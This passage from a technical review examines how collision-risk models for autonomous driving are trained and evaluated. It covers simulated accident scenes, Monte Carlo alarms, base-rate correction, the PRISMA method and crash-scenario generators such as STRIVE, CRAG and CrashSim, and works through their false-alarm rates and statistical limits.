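*Deep Predictive Models for Collision Risk Assessment in Autonomous Driving* (Strickland, Fainekos and Ben Amor, 2017) came closer to testing the claim about unlisted cases. Its network received camera images instead of coordinates. Two cars met at a simulated intersection, and the host car carried up to three cameras, one behind the windscreen and one at each wing mirror. In the four scenarios, the other car came from the right, from the left, or from the opposite direction, either in its own lane or in the host's.

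The other car always accelerated at full power from the start, and the host started after a delay. When the cars' paths crossed, that delay alone decided whether they collided, much as a time shift does in the 2007 recipe. The oncoming car in its own lane never hit the host, and the one in the host's lane always did, so in those two scenarios the network only had to detect which lane the other car was in. None of the four scenarios was a left turn across oncoming traffic.

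The network used five frames, a quarter of a second of video, to predict whether a collision was coming. Its accuracy was about 82% with three cameras and 69% to 75% with any single one. Adding the host vehicle's speed and driving commands made no statistically significant difference. Across ten rounds of testing with all the inputs, accuracy ranged from 68% to 94%. The average is inflated because Strickland and colleagues cut every simulated run into overlapping sequences and shuffled them before splitting them into training and test sets. A test sequence could therefore come from the same run as a training sequence, a moment earlier or later.

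On test scenes that did not resemble the training scenes, the network's accuracy was only somewhat above 68%. Its Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction, dropped from above 0.6 to somewhat above 0.35. The network therefore generalized partly to cases nobody had listed. Strickland and colleagues did not consider simulation sufficient. They used it because no suitable set of real recordings existed yet, and they suggested that airbag deployments could one day provide the labels.

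### Training a network or sampling directly

If the designer already knows how the cars move, training a network may be unnecessary. The simulator can estimate the risk by Monte Carlo sampling, and a simple one may be fast enough to do so in a moving car. *Optimal Alarms for Vehicular Collision Detection* (Motro, Ghosh and Bhat, 2017) compares the two options on a left turn across oncoming traffic.

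They began with when an alarm should sound. Let R_FN be the cost of missing a collision and R_FP the cost of a false alarm. If the probability of a collision is p, staying silent costs R_FN × p on average and sounding the alarm costs R_FP × (1 − p). The alarm is worth it when

$$p > \frac{R_{FP}}{R_{FN} + R_{FP}}$$

If a missed collision is as bad as 10 false alarms, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. If it is as bad as 100, the threshold is about 1%.

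Motro and colleagues simulated two cars as 5-by-2-metre rectangles moving along fixed paths at nearly constant speed, with random errors. To get enough close encounters, they placed the cars within ten metres of each other and moved them backwards in time to find the starting positions. The cars collided within one second in 4.0% of the scenes. They trained a network with 150 neurons on a million simulations and compared it with Monte Carlo sampling at different numbers of runs. The reference was an alarm based on 20,000 samples, which is very accurate but too slow to use. The table gives each method's running time and how much worse it performed than the reference, measured in false alarms per scene.

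| Method | Running time | Extra cost if a miss equals 10 false alarms | Extra cost if a miss equals 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 samples | 6 ms | 0.031 | 0.387 |
| 100 samples | 8 ms | 0.002 | 0.029 |
| 1,000 samples | 23 ms | 0.000 | 0.004 |
| Trained network | 0.1 ms | 0.034 | 0.195 |

The reference alarm, which is the best possible, has a loss of 0.120 and 0.255 in the two cases, and the network's loss is 28% and 76% higher. A hundred samples come within 2% and 11% of the reference loss in 8 milliseconds. Motro and colleagues prove that the network's extra loss above the best possible is at most (R_FN + R_FP) times its root-mean-square error. When a miss counts as much as 100 false alarms, an error of one percentage point can therefore add as much loss as a false alarm in every scene.

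Speed is thus a weak reason to train on hand-specified scenes when only two cars are involved and the motion model is simple. Motro and colleagues add that a network has to be retrained on new simulations whenever the motion model, the sensors' error model or the time horizon changes, whereas a sampler needs only the new setting. The better reason to use a network is that it can work from camera images, as Strickland's did, while sampling needs a motion model and the positions of the cars. A network can also handle crowded scenes that would take a great deal of sampling.

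Their experiment also shows how many false alarms are unavoidable. When a miss is weighted as heavily as 100 false alarms, the reference alarm, which is based on almost perfect knowledge of the risk, misses 1.8% of collisions and sounds in 19% of safe scenes. For collisions within 2.5 seconds, it sounds in 56% of safe scenes. An alarm that never misses a collision will often sound in safe scenes, because the outcome is still uncertain at the time of the warning.

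### More accident types and heavier traffic

Designers worried about leaving out accident types can draw on a longer list. *Enhanced Transfer Learning for Autonomous Driving with Systematic Accident Simulation* (Akhauri, Zheng and Lin, 2020) takes its accident types from a US government report on pre-crash situations. The paper lists fifteen accident types, eight of them at intersections, including left turns across oncoming traffic with and without signals. Each simulation has one car that drives properly and one that drives dangerously. The cars follow waypoints, which guide steering loosely, much like the checkpoints of 2007. In the intersection scenes, both cars start at the same distance from the centre.

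Six quantities vary from run to run: the cars' mass, speed and braking force, the amount of fog, and the length and width of a lane change. Akhauri and colleagues took the distributions of speed and mass from published studies and set the other four by judgement. The cars collided in 28.97% of about 1,000 ten-second runs. They also kept the near misses, reasoning that careful drivers avoid those too.

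Their network predicted steering angles from dashcam images, not collision risk. Akhauri and colleagues trained it on the simulated accidents and then on real driving, and compared it with the same network trained only on real driving. In another simulator, DeepDrive, they show one lane change and one intersection where the pretrained network avoids a crash and the other does not. The pretrained network's steering was also closer to the human driver's on 166 real images. These results provide little evidence about collisions. Only two examples involve avoiding a crash, and there was no comparison with a network pretrained on ordinary simulated driving, so the gain may come from the additional road data rather than the accidents. Akhauri and colleagues acknowledge that, without labelled recordings of real crashes, they could not easily test the effect of the accident data directly.

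In *Collision Probability Distribution Estimation via Temporal Difference Learning* (2024), Steinecker, Luettel and Maehlisch trained a risk model, CollisionPro, and let collisions arise from traffic instead of staging each one. They filled a small town in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, with 30 vehicles and 30 pedestrians. Many of the vehicles sped, ignored traffic lights or followed too closely, and the host vehicle drove 25% above the limit. Of 2,000 simulated drives, 744 ended in a collision.

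CollisionPro returns twenty probabilities, one for a collision within 0.1 seconds, one for 0.2 seconds, and so on up to 2 seconds. It learns them by temporal-difference learning, a technique from reinforcement learning that uses a model's later estimates to correct its earlier ones. The chance of a collision within 2 seconds equals the chance of one in the next 0.1 seconds plus the chance of getting through that moment and colliding in the remaining 1.9. In symbols, with c equal to 1 if the car collides in the next step and 0 otherwise, the probability of a collision within i steps is

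$$p_i(x_t) = E\left[c_{t+1} + (1 - c_{t+1})\,p_{i-1}(x_{t+1})\right]$$

The network's estimate for 1.9 seconds, made one step later, can therefore serve as a target for its 2-second estimate. A moment before a near miss then gets a graded target even though no collision followed, which reduces the problem that each scene happens only once. Steinecker and colleagues blend targets from up to ten steps ahead.

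Steinecker and colleagues tested the model on 50 new collisions. The 2-second estimate exceeded 10% in 98% of cases during the last 0.4 seconds before impact, but in only half of cases between 1.6 and 2 seconds before impact, when a driver could still react. They do not count false alarms, arguing that a scene with a 10% risk and no collision is not an error. That is true of a single scene, but the estimates can be tested across many scenes, since about a tenth of those rated at 10% should end in a collision. The average error they report, which settles near zero, covers only part of that test.

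### What has followed

Most of this work is old, but engineers still write accident templates by hand, now in richer simulators. *DeepAccident* and *DiffScene* both reproduce accidents in CARLA from templates based on US crash reports. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) criticises both for covering only collisions at intersections and introduces a larger dataset, CARLA-Collide, with many kinds of automatically generated collisions.

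*NSF-HRPT* (Zhao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents perhaps the closest descendant of the 2007 network among recent risk models. The model estimates the time to collision for every road user in a video. Zhao and colleagues built 800 CARLA scenes, with ten variations on each of ten routes for each of eight pre-crash types. They held out a fifth of the scenes for testing and trained the model on the rest. Its average precision, a measure that rewards catching collisions without raising false alarms, was 84.3% across the eight types and 80% for unprotected left turns, compared with 79.3% and 75% for the best competing model. The five-point lead on left turns is thin evidence because the test set has only 20 scenes of each type. On real dashcam video, the model scored well below the best competitor until Zhao and colleagues added image models pretrained on other data.

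The most radical modern form of this view replaces hand-written movements with self-play, in which a driving program practises against copies of itself. The designer specifies the physics, the road and a reward for reaching a goal safely, and the program learns to drive by trial and error. The best-known system, Gigaflow, learned entirely on synthetic maps and without human demonstrations, according to *TerraZero* (2026). All of Gigaflow's road users move by the same equations, whereas *SHRED* (2026) gives vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists their own dynamics and rewards, also without recorded trajectories. Self-play answers one objection to the 2007 recipe, because the cars react to each other.

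Self-play does not establish how people behave. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), cars trained on a map of Tartu, Estonia, negotiated specially constructed intersections without collisions, but they ignored stop signs and relied too heavily on others to cooperate. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) warn that pure self-play can produce effective driving conventions that are incompatible with people's, and they add 30 minutes of human driving data to address this. These systems also learn to drive, not to estimate risk. A risk model needs drivers who fail as often as real ones do, and a reward for safe driving contains no information about that rate.

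### What 97.9% would mean on the road

A score from simulated validation scenes measures how well a network has learned the simulator, which can differ from how well it performs on real roads. Tatematsu and Takahashi report in *Multi-Stage VLM Pipeline for Zero-Shot Traffic Accident Understanding* (2026) that, in a 2026 competition on analysing accidents in surveillance video, training models on CARLA clips raised their simulated validation score and lowered their score on real video. Even if the 2007 scores carried over to the road perfectly, they would mean something different there, because collisions made up 57% of the validation scenes but make up a tiny share of real crossings.

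If the paper's terse column headings mean accuracy on the 1,138 collision scenes and accuracy on all 2,000 scenes, the larger network missed 7 collisions (0.6%) and raised 35 false alarms among the 862 other scenes, for 42 errors in all. On the same reading, the smaller network made 116 errors, all false alarms.

| Network | Missed collisions | False alarms | False alarms per safe scene |
|---|---|---|---|
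| 23 state neurons | 7 of 1,138 | 35 of 862 | 4.1% |
| 20 state neurons | 0 of 1,138 | 116 of 862 | 13.5% |

The count treats every scene without a collision as safe. The teacher function may have rated some of them as risky because of a broken rule, so a few of the 35 errors could be missed violations.

Now suppose one crossing in 10,000 is dangerous. The larger network would warn of the dangerous one and raise a false alarm at about 4.1% of the 9,999 safe ones, or roughly 400 false alarms for every true one. A driver who crosses 20 intersections a day would hear a false alarm on most days and a justified one about every year and a half. The smaller network would raise about 1,350 false alarms for every true one.

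One crash per 10,000 crossings is a high estimate. At four crashes per million miles and one intersection per mile, at most one crossing in 250,000 would end in a crash, even if every crash happened at an intersection. The ratio would then be about 10,000 to one.

The base rate of dangerous crossings can change which network is better. If a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, the larger network's errors on the validation scenes are equivalent to 735 false alarms and the smaller network's to 116, so an engineer would pick the smaller one. On 10,000 real crossings with one dangerous case, the larger network's errors are equivalent to about 407 false alarms and the smaller network's to about 1,350.

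The calculation may overstate the false alarms, because the 2007 generator put two cars on crossing paths in every scene, whereas at many real crossings no other car is near. If nine crossings in ten are so safe that the network never reacts, and the tenth resembles the simulated scenes, the ratio falls from 400 to about 40. A few of those false alarms would also be near misses that deserved a warning.

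The validation set was in any case too small to show that a network is good enough. If one crossing in 10,000 is dangerous, a network needs a false-alarm rate of about 0.01% to raise only one false alarm for each true one. Even a network with no false alarms in 862 safe scenes could have a true rate of up to about 0.35%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 0.01% takes some 30,000 safe scenes without a false alarm. Simulation can easily provide that many, provided that they resemble safe crossings on real roads.

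### Correcting for the base rate

Defenders of simulated training have a good reply to part of this. They include many collisions in the training data deliberately, and simple arithmetic can correct the resulting distortion afterwards. In *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker compare this to a medical study that recruits equal numbers of sick and healthy people. A model trained on such a study overstates the risk for everyone else, but in a known way.

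The correction is easiest to see in odds, which are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it does not happen. By Bayes' theorem, the odds of a collision given a scene x are the odds before anyone looks at the scene, times a ratio that describes how typical the scene is of collisions:

$$\frac{P(C|x)}{1-P(C|x)} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{p(x|C)}{p(x|\text{safe})}$$

Here π is the base rate. If only the base rate differs between the training set and the road, the ratio on the right stays the same, and it drops out when one set of odds is divided by the other:

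$$\text{odds}_{road} = \text{odds}_{train}\cdot\frac{\pi_{road}/(1-\pi_{road})}{\pi_{train}/(1-\pi_{train})}$$

If the training half had the same mixture of 1,138 collisions to 862 other scenes, the training odds are 1.32 to 1. If one crossing in 10,000 is dangerous, the odds on the road are 1 to 9,999, so the correction divides the network's odds by about 13,200. An output of 0.5, which counted as an alarm in 2007, becomes a risk of less than 1 in 13,000. An output of 0.99 becomes about 0.7%, and one of 0.9999 becomes 43%. If a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, Motro and colleagues' threshold of about 1% corresponds to an original output of 0.9925, and the alarm should have sounded at that level instead of at 0.5.

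The correction improves the calibration of the probabilities but does not make the network better at telling dangerous scenes from safe ones. It keeps the ranking of the scenes and moves the threshold, so reducing false alarms may mean missing more collisions. It also magnifies differences between outputs very close to 1. The difference between 0.99 and 0.9999 barely affects the training error, but after the correction it separates a negligible risk from an emergency. A network trained on 2,000 scenes has had little chance to learn that difference. The correction does not shrink the network's own errors either. As *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) notes, an error in the log odds stays the same size, so a network that overstates the odds threefold in training also overstates them threefold on the road.

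The formula requires the network's outputs to be probabilities. Training on plain collision labels with squared error moves the outputs towards probabilities, but Chinea and Parent's targets also counted broken rules. The formula also requires the base rate of collisions on the road. Saerens and colleagues' algorithm estimates base rates from new, unlabelled data. In an artificial test with a true rate of 10%, its estimates averaged 14.7%. That is accurate enough for many purposes but not for distinguishing one in 10,000 from one in 100,000, so accident statistics are the better source for collisions.

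The most important condition is that scenes within each class follow the same distribution in training and on the road. Saerens and colleagues state this as a sampling rule, under which the researcher may choose training examples by their class but not by their other features. A medical study can come close to following the rule by recruiting patients and healthy people at random, but a designer who specifies scenes by hand chooses everything about them. In the safe scenes of 2007, two cars happen to miss each other, while in many real safe crossings a driver sees the other car and waits. The cars in the simulated collisions keep to their curves whatever happens, but real collisions often involve a driver who brakes too late or looks the wrong way.

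Steinecker and colleagues had the same problem. Their host vehicle crashed at least 4.5 times an hour, assuming all 2,000 drives lasted the full five minutes. At the US rate of four crashes per million miles, a car averaging 30 miles per hour would crash about once in 8,300 hours. During training, they sampled collision-related moments ten times as often as others and gave them a tenth of the weight. The weighting cancels the oversampling, but the simulator's own collision rate is still tens of thousands of times too high.

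They also suggest provoking collisions by choosing difficult conditions, such as complex intersections or bad weather. This is sound because choosing some scenes more often than others does not change the risk within any of them. *Shift Happens* (2021) calls this covariate shift and distinguishes it from concept shift, in which the relation between scene and outcome changes and a correction is generally hard to find. Filling the town with drivers who speed and ignore traffic lights causes concept shift, unless the model's input shows how each driver behaves.

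Simulated drivers who never brake cause the same problem, and a single correction factor cannot fix it. If 99% of real oncoming drivers would brake in time when a collision is three seconds away, but only 20% when it is one second away, a simulator whose drivers never brake overstates the risk by a factor of 100 at three seconds and 1.25 at one second. To correct this, the designer has to know how often real drivers brake in each kind of scene, which cannot be calculated from the geometry of a collision.

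## The case for scenes estimated from traffic and crash records

Researchers have to measure how often real drivers brake in each kind of scene. Those who favor scenes estimated from records would also use data to set the distributions of everything else the simulator draws at random, because they think a risk figure is meaningful only if scenes occur in the simulation as often as on the road, and in the same combinations.

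This may seem to ask too much, since a designer can show a network some scenes more often than they occur without changing the risk within any of them. That holds only if the model's input contains everything that matters, and it never does. Li and colleagues divide a traffic scene into the measurable movement of the vehicles X, the environment E, such as weather and road surface, and the hidden state of the drivers H, such as their attention. A risk model usually receives only X, so the quantity it has to learn is

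$$\Pr(Y=1|X) = \int \Pr(Y=1|X,E,H)\,p(E,H|X)\,dE\,dH$$

where Y = 1 stands for a crash. The risk is an average over weather and attention, weighted by how often each accompanies the movement X. A simulator with perfect physics and the wrong weights returns the wrong risk.

How often conditions occur together matters as much as how often each one occurs. Li and colleagues criticise simulators for almost always randomising physical parameters independently, which misses dangerous combinations such as a slippery road, late braking and poor visibility. Suppose the road is wet in 10% of scenes, visibility is poor in 10% and the driver brakes late in 5%. Independent draws produce all three together in 0.05% of scenes. Suppose that in real traffic, however, half of the wet scenes also have poor visibility, and a fifth of drivers brake late in those. The combination then occurs in 1% of scenes, twenty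 times as often, although each condition is as common overall as before. If most crashes come from that combination, the simulator substantially understates the risk, and checking each parameter separately does not reveal the error.

Time-shifting has a related flaw. It pairs every turning movement with every arrival time of the oncoming car, but real drivers choose when to turn, and few begin a slow turn when that car is already close.

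### PRISMA: replaying what drivers did next

PRISMA, the method of de Gelder and colleagues, uses recorded traffic to estimate P(C|x). It represents the present situation x and the possible future y as lists of numbers and estimates p(y|x) from the recordings. It then simulates many futures for each of a large set of situations and fits a regression that quickly estimates the risk of a new situation.

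The estimate of p(y|x) rests on kernel density estimation. Suppose the recordings contain N situations, each with its starting point xᵢ and the future yᵢ that followed. The estimated joint density is

$$\hat{p}(x,y) = \frac{K_H(x-x_1,\,y-y_1) + \dots + K_H(x-x_N,\,y-y_N)}{N}$$

where K_H is a small bell-shaped bump whose width depends on the matrix H. The formula puts one bump on every recorded situation and adds them up, so the density is high where recordings are plentiful. Dividing by p(x) gives p(y|x). To draw a future for a new scene, the program picks a recorded situation at random, favouring those whose starting point resembles the present one, and changes it slightly. The simulator replays, with small variations, what other drivers did next in similar circumstances.

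Chinea and Parent chose a gamma distribution for speed and a normal one for direction. De Gelder and colleagues avoid choosing a distribution's shape in advance because the wrong shape can fit badly, and the right one may change as more data come in. This limits the number of variables they can handle, because when many numbers describe each situation, even a large data set covers few of the possible combinations and the estimate becomes unreliable. They therefore compress the numbers with a singular value decomposition, which finds the few basic patterns that account for most of the variation and describes each situation as a mixture of them.

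For each sampled future, a simulator then calculates how the car under study responds. PRISMA records the smallest gap in runs without a crash and the speed difference at impact, as a negative number, in runs with one. This keeps information that a simple count of crashes would lose, such as whether the car had 10 centimetres or 30 metres to spare. PRISMA puts a bump on each of these results as well, and takes the part of the total that lies below zero as the risk. Several near misses can therefore produce a risk above zero even when no run ends in a crash.

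The simulations are too slow for a moving car, so PRISMA runs them in advance for m chosen situations x′ₖ and interpolates:

$$\hat{P}(C|x) \approx \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{m} K(x - x'_k)\,\hat{P}(C|x'_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{m} K(x - x'_k)}$$

This is the Nadaraya-Watson estimator, an average of the stored risks that gives more weight to situations close to the present one. Its result always lies between 0 and 1. It does the same job as the neural network in other approaches but needs no training.

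The method is flexible in other ways. The event C can be a near miss instead of a crash, and the simulated driver can be an automated driving system. If several pedestrians are crossing, the user can calculate the risk for each one and combine them as

$$1 - \prod_j \left(1 - P(C_j|x^j)\right)$$

which assumes that the risk from one pedestrian does not depend on the others. At an intersection that is doubtful, since a driver who is watching one pedestrian may overlook the next.

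### Car-following on American motorways

De Gelder and colleagues tried PRISMA on one car following another, using NGSIM, a set of vehicle trajectories extracted from video of several US motorways. They found 18,182 interactions between a leading and a following car and took one situation from every second of each, which gave 469,453 situations.

The present situation consists of the speeds of both cars, the leader's acceleration and the logarithm of the gap. The future is the leader's speed at 50 moments over the next five seconds. With the leader's present speed and acceleration, that makes 52 numbers to estimate jointly, which the decomposition reduces to four. Because the leader's present speed and acceleration are fixed in a given scene, only two numbers are free to vary between simulated futures. Two are enough for gentle changes of speed but may be too few for emergency braking, which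 is so rare that it contributes little to the overall variation and therefore has little influence on the patterns the decomposition keeps. De Gelder and colleagues repeated the study with three and five numbers. Three gave nearly the same results as four, and five gave a less smooth measure.

The data determine only the leader's behaviour. For the follower, the team used an existing driver model with an added reaction time, which averages 0.92 seconds with a standard deviation of 0.28, and a maximum braking strength that averages 9.7 metres per second squared. Both distributions come from earlier literature. Only about one draw in 50,000 gives a reaction time longer than three seconds, and drivers looking at a phone are surely more common than that. De Gelder and colleagues acknowledge that real responses may differ from the assumed ones, and suggest adding the driver's state, such as whether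 their eyes are on the road, to the description of the scene.

The recordings are probably too short to have supplied this missing half. At one situation per second, the 469,453 situations cover about 130 hours of driving. The US rate is about one crash per 8,300 hours, so we would expect about a sixtieth of a crash in that time. All the collisions behind PRISMA's estimates therefore come from combining measured leaders with assumed followers.

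In one worked example, a car travels at 25 metres per second, 20 metres behind a car moving at a steady 12 metres per second. The time-to-collision is 1.5 seconds and the time gap between the cars is 0.8 seconds, both of which traffic engineers consider unsafe. PRISMA estimates the crash probability at about 14%.

That number depends heavily on the assumptions. To check their method, de Gelder and colleagues reproduced a 2014 measure by Wang and Stamatiadis. It uses the same reaction times and braking strengths but assumes that the leader keeps a constant speed and the follower brakes as hard as possible. With this measure, a follower in this example who brakes at 9.7 metres per second squared has to react within 0.87 seconds to avoid a crash. About half of drivers take longer, so the crash probability is about 50%, more than three times PRISMA's figure.

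The difference could come from the leaders' recorded behaviour, the driver model or the interpolation. The published interpolation settings are very coarse for the gap between the cars. Read literally, they give a stored situation with a gap seven times larger about 60% of the weight of one with the same gap, which would blend dangerous scenes with harmless ones.

The published rule for the number of simulations is also loose. De Gelder and colleagues run at least ten per situation and continue until the estimated variance of the risk, P(1 − P)/N, is below 0.1. Since P(1 − P) is never more than 0.25, ten runs always satisfy the rule. If they meant the standard error instead, the rule would require at most about 25 runs. For a true risk of 14%, simply counting crashes in ten runs gives a standard error of 11 percentage points. Using near misses and averaging over neighbouring situations both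 reduce that error, and the 10,129 stored situations provide plenty of neighbours. Still, this kind of design is better at distinguishing a 10% risk from a 90% risk than a risk of one in 1,000 from one in 10,000.

### Checking a measure when nobody knows the true risk

De Gelder and colleagues acknowledge that there is no known ground truth for risk. In one of their test scenes, the lead vehicle slows from 20 to 10 metres per second and the following vehicle brakes late, coming within 5.4 metres without hitting it. PRISMA's risk estimate rises almost to 1. In another scene, the following vehicle starts 8.5 metres closer and collides, and PRISMA's estimate rises sooner than Wang and Stamatiadis's. The team declines to call the earlier rise an advantage because nobody knows the true risk at that moment.

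They instead tested whether the measure moves in the right direction. Risk should increase with the difference in speed, the follower's own speed and the driver's reaction time, and decrease with the gap and the braking strength. They computed the slope of the measure with respect to each quantity at 100,000 points. Over 99% of the slopes for speed difference had the expected sign. At least 5% of the slopes for the follower's own speed had the wrong sign, though by tiny amounts.

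This benchmark can catch a badly built measure, but it does not test whether the estimated level of risk is correct. Halving every output of PRISMA would not change the sign of any slope, so the measure would still pass. De Gelder and colleagues say that the test supports no claim about accuracy. They note that, because PRISMA returns a probability, a large enough set of real recordings could show whether scenes rated at 1% end in a crash one time in a hundred. That check and any application to crossing traffic remain future work.

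PRISMA also lets users fill in p(y|x) from published statistics or assumptions where recordings are scarce. Its approach is therefore closer to the first camp's than it seems, and the disagreement is about which parts of the simulation an engineer may leave to judgement.

### What crash records add

The odds form of Bayes' theorem can estimate the crash risk of a scene x from three sources. Accident statistics give the base rate of crashes, π. Traffic recordings give p(x|safe), the distribution of scenes that did not lead to a crash, and crash records give p(x|C), the distribution of scenes that did. Suppose one left turn in 250,000 ends in a crash. If 20% of left-turn crashes begin with an oncoming car three to four seconds away, and 5% of safe left turns do, then turning in front of such a car is four times as risky as the average left turn, and about one such turn in 62,500 ends in a crash.

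Crash records cannot do the work alone, because recordings have the same sampling error as simulated runs. For N independent observations with a crash probability p, Li and colleagues put the smallest possible relative error of an unbiased estimate at about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{Np}}$$

The relative error in an estimated crash rate is roughly one over the square root of the expected number of crashes. The 1,340 crashes tabulated from SHRP 2 would therefore give the average crash rate to within about 3%, and the fewer than fifty left-turn crashes among them would give the left-turn rate to within about 14%. If an analyst divided those left-turn crashes into ten kinds, each kind would have about five crashes and an error of about 45%. A risk model needs estimates for many more than ten kinds of scene. Hidden conditions such as weather and driver attention make the problem worse by blurring the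 relation between what the sensors record and what happens next.

Police records cover millions of crashes but have little detail about the seconds before them, and Li and colleagues note that the records miss 30% to 40% of minor or non-injury crashes. Naturalistic driving data have that detail but include few serious crashes.

*Simulating the Unseen*, a position paper, proposes learning from near misses, both recorded and synthetic. Generators would start from real scenes and produce encounters that could have ended badly under slightly different circumstances. Some of these encounters would then be discarded until the simulated crash rate per kilometre matched the real one. The paper does not test this proposal.

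Li and colleagues also argue mathematically that counting near misses along with crashes lowers the relative error. With N observations, a crash probability of p and a near-miss share of α, the error falls from 1/√(Np) to about 1/√(N(p + α)). For example, a billion observations with a crash probability of one in ten million contain 100 crashes, which gives an error of 10%. If near misses are a hundred times as common as crashes, there are 10,100 events and the error falls to about 1%.

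That 1%, however, is the error in the rate of crashes and near misses combined. To get the crash rate, an analyst must also know what share of these events are crashes, and having only 100 crashes still limits the precision of that share. The argument is also somewhat circular, because Li and colleagues define a near miss as a safe scene whose estimated crash probability exceeds a threshold, so a model must be able to estimate risk before it can pick the examples. Near misses can still be very useful for ranking scenes from safe to dangerous if matching to real crash rates sets the absolute level of risk.

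### A learned traffic prior, 2021

Several research groups have built generators along these lines, mostly to test automated vehicles rather than to train risk models. *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2021) introduced STRIVE, an influential early generator designed to make a driving program crash in plausible traffic.

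STRIVE first trains a neural network on nuScenes to predict how all the vehicles in a scene will move. The network represents each vehicle's possible futures by a short list of numbers and estimates how probable each list is, which is the "learned prior". STRIVE then takes a real scene and adjusts these numbers step by step until some vehicle collides with the driving program, with a penalty for improbable movements. This caused a rule-based driving program to crash in 27.4% of scenes, against 1.2% when the scenes were left unchanged. A further search found a way to avoid the crash in 86.8% of those cases. STRIVE's colliding vehicles also accelerated less sharply and left the road less often than those produced by a method that simply steered one car towards the target.

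NuScenes contains no collisions, so a crash is always improbable under the learned prior. Rempe and colleagues found it hard to make a vehicle collide under a strong penalty for improbable movement, so they reduced the penalty almost to zero for the vehicle most likely to hit the driving program's car. The data thus shaped the surrounding traffic and the start of the scene but had the least influence on the movement that caused the crash.

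### A generator that learns from 21,000 simulated crashes

Lu and colleagues (2025) try to fill that gap with crash examples. Their generator, CRAG, learns from the risky states described earlier, 7,000 for each of three collision types. Each state describes one moment with seven numbers: the cars' relative position in two directions, the sine and cosine of the angle between them, the difference in speed, and both speeds. It doesn't include how the drivers got there.

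A small network compresses each snapshot to five numbers, and the three collision types form separate groups in this compressed space. On one-way roads, automatic grouping of the compressed snapshots matched the true types with a purity of 0.99, against 0.58 for the raw numbers. During a simulation, a motion predictor trained on normal driving moves the traffic. When a vehicle comes close to one of the crash groups, CRAG makes up to 30 small adjustments to the predictor so that its next movements lead further towards that group. The limit on the adjustments is meant to keep the driving plausible.

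For intersections, Lu and colleagues compared CRAG with a simpler method that always picks the riskiest movement the predictor suggests. The table shows the share of simulations that ended in any collision and the share that ended in the intended type of collision.

| Intended collision | Any collision, simpler method | Any collision, CRAG | Intended type, simpler method | Intended type, CRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
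| Left sideswipe | 5.2% | 16.0% | 1.0% | 5.7% |
| Right sideswipe | 4.6% | 11.3% | 1.4% | 5.9% |
| Front impact | 5.6% | 19.3% | 1.2% | 3.5% |

CRAG causes two to four times as many collisions as the simpler method, but most are of a different type from the one requested. With CRAG, the cars' final positions also resemble the crash examples much more closely. Lu and colleagues interpret this resemblance as fidelity to real risky behaviour, but that conclusion depends on where the examples came from.

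### CrashSim and the seconds before impact

In real crashes, somebody usually notices the danger but brakes or swerves too late. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors*, criticise earlier generators for leaving this out. Their system, CrashSim, retrieves a similar real case to guide each new scene, so it can work with a small number of crashes.

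The library consists of trajectories that other researchers had reconstructed from SHRP 2's crashes and near-crashes. Peng and colleagues sorted them into 16 kinds of interaction, following a US government list of pre-crash situations, and cut them into windows of eight seconds. To make a new crash, CrashSim goes through the following steps:

1. A model that can interpret images and text, GPT-4o, looks at a nuScenes scene from above and picks a vehicle that could plausibly become dangerous. Its instructions include statistics on how common each type of crash is.
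2. A search finds the most similar case in the library, first by type of interaction, then by event and finally by the pattern of movement. If nothing is similar enough, CrashSim goes on without a guide.
3. The program takes the case's sequence of distances and turns, and applies it to the chosen vehicle from its present position.
4. A generative model trained on nuScenes produces movements for all the surrounding vehicles. A set of penalties pulls the chosen vehicle towards the retrieved movement and towards the moments at which the real driver entered each stage of the crash.

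The stages are forming an intention, becoming aware of the risk, responding to the emergency, and colliding. Fixed rules on time-to-collision, closing speed, distance and braking determine when each stage begins.

Emergency response took up 22% of the sequence in CrashSim's crashes, compared with 32% in real ones. Without the retrieved cases, CrashSim's share fell to 12%, so retrieval closed half of the gap with real crashes. Two earlier generators, STRIVE and LD-scene, showed hardly any emergency response, and their vehicles mostly kept accelerating into the conflict.

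Peng and colleagues also compared CrashSim's mix of crash types with real statistics using total variation distance, the share of crashes that would have to change category for the two mixes to match. The distance was 0.093 for CrashSim and 0.281 for a version without the model that picks the vehicle. Lane-change crashes remained too common because nuScenes contains many cars in neighbouring lanes.

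These are the best realism figures among the generators described here, but they partly reflect the information Peng and colleagues gave the generator. The penalties favour scenes that match the timing of the retrieved crashes, and the instructions to GPT-4o contain the crash-type statistics, so agreement with similar data is a weaker test than agreement with crashes from elsewhere. The library also includes near-crashes, which under definitions like SHRP 2's require a rapid evasive manoeuvre, so drivers who never reacted are likely to be underrepresented.

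Training a risk model on CrashSim's scenes would raise a further problem. Peng and colleagues made a set of over 4,000 crashes and near-crashes, nuCrash, in which the other driver responds to the danger but the car carrying the sensors follows its recorded path whatever happens. That suits their purpose, since a driving program takes over that car during a test, but a risk model trained on the unmodified set would learn the risk of a car whose driver never reacts to danger.

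### When the crash data are themselves simulated

None of the 42,000 risky states in Lu and colleagues' paper comes from a recorded crash, although its title includes the phrase "from Human Crash Data". Half are the mistimed motorway encounters, and half are intersection collisions generated by a learned motion predictor. The predictor was trained mainly on normal driving, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that such a model seldom produces meaningful accidents. Its collisions probably show where the predictor makes mistakes, which may not be where people make them. Any resemblance between CRAG's crashes and these examples therefore shows only that two simulations agree.

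In Bayes' theorem, p(x|C) then describes simulated crashes. A risk model trained on them will assign high risk to scenes in which the predictor fails. If the predictor's simulated drivers tend to cut corners near cyclists, the model will overrate the risk of those scenes, and if they never look at a phone, it will underrate the risk of all scenes in which phone use matters. Calling these crashes "crash data" makes the problem worse, because readers may assume that someone has checked them against reality.

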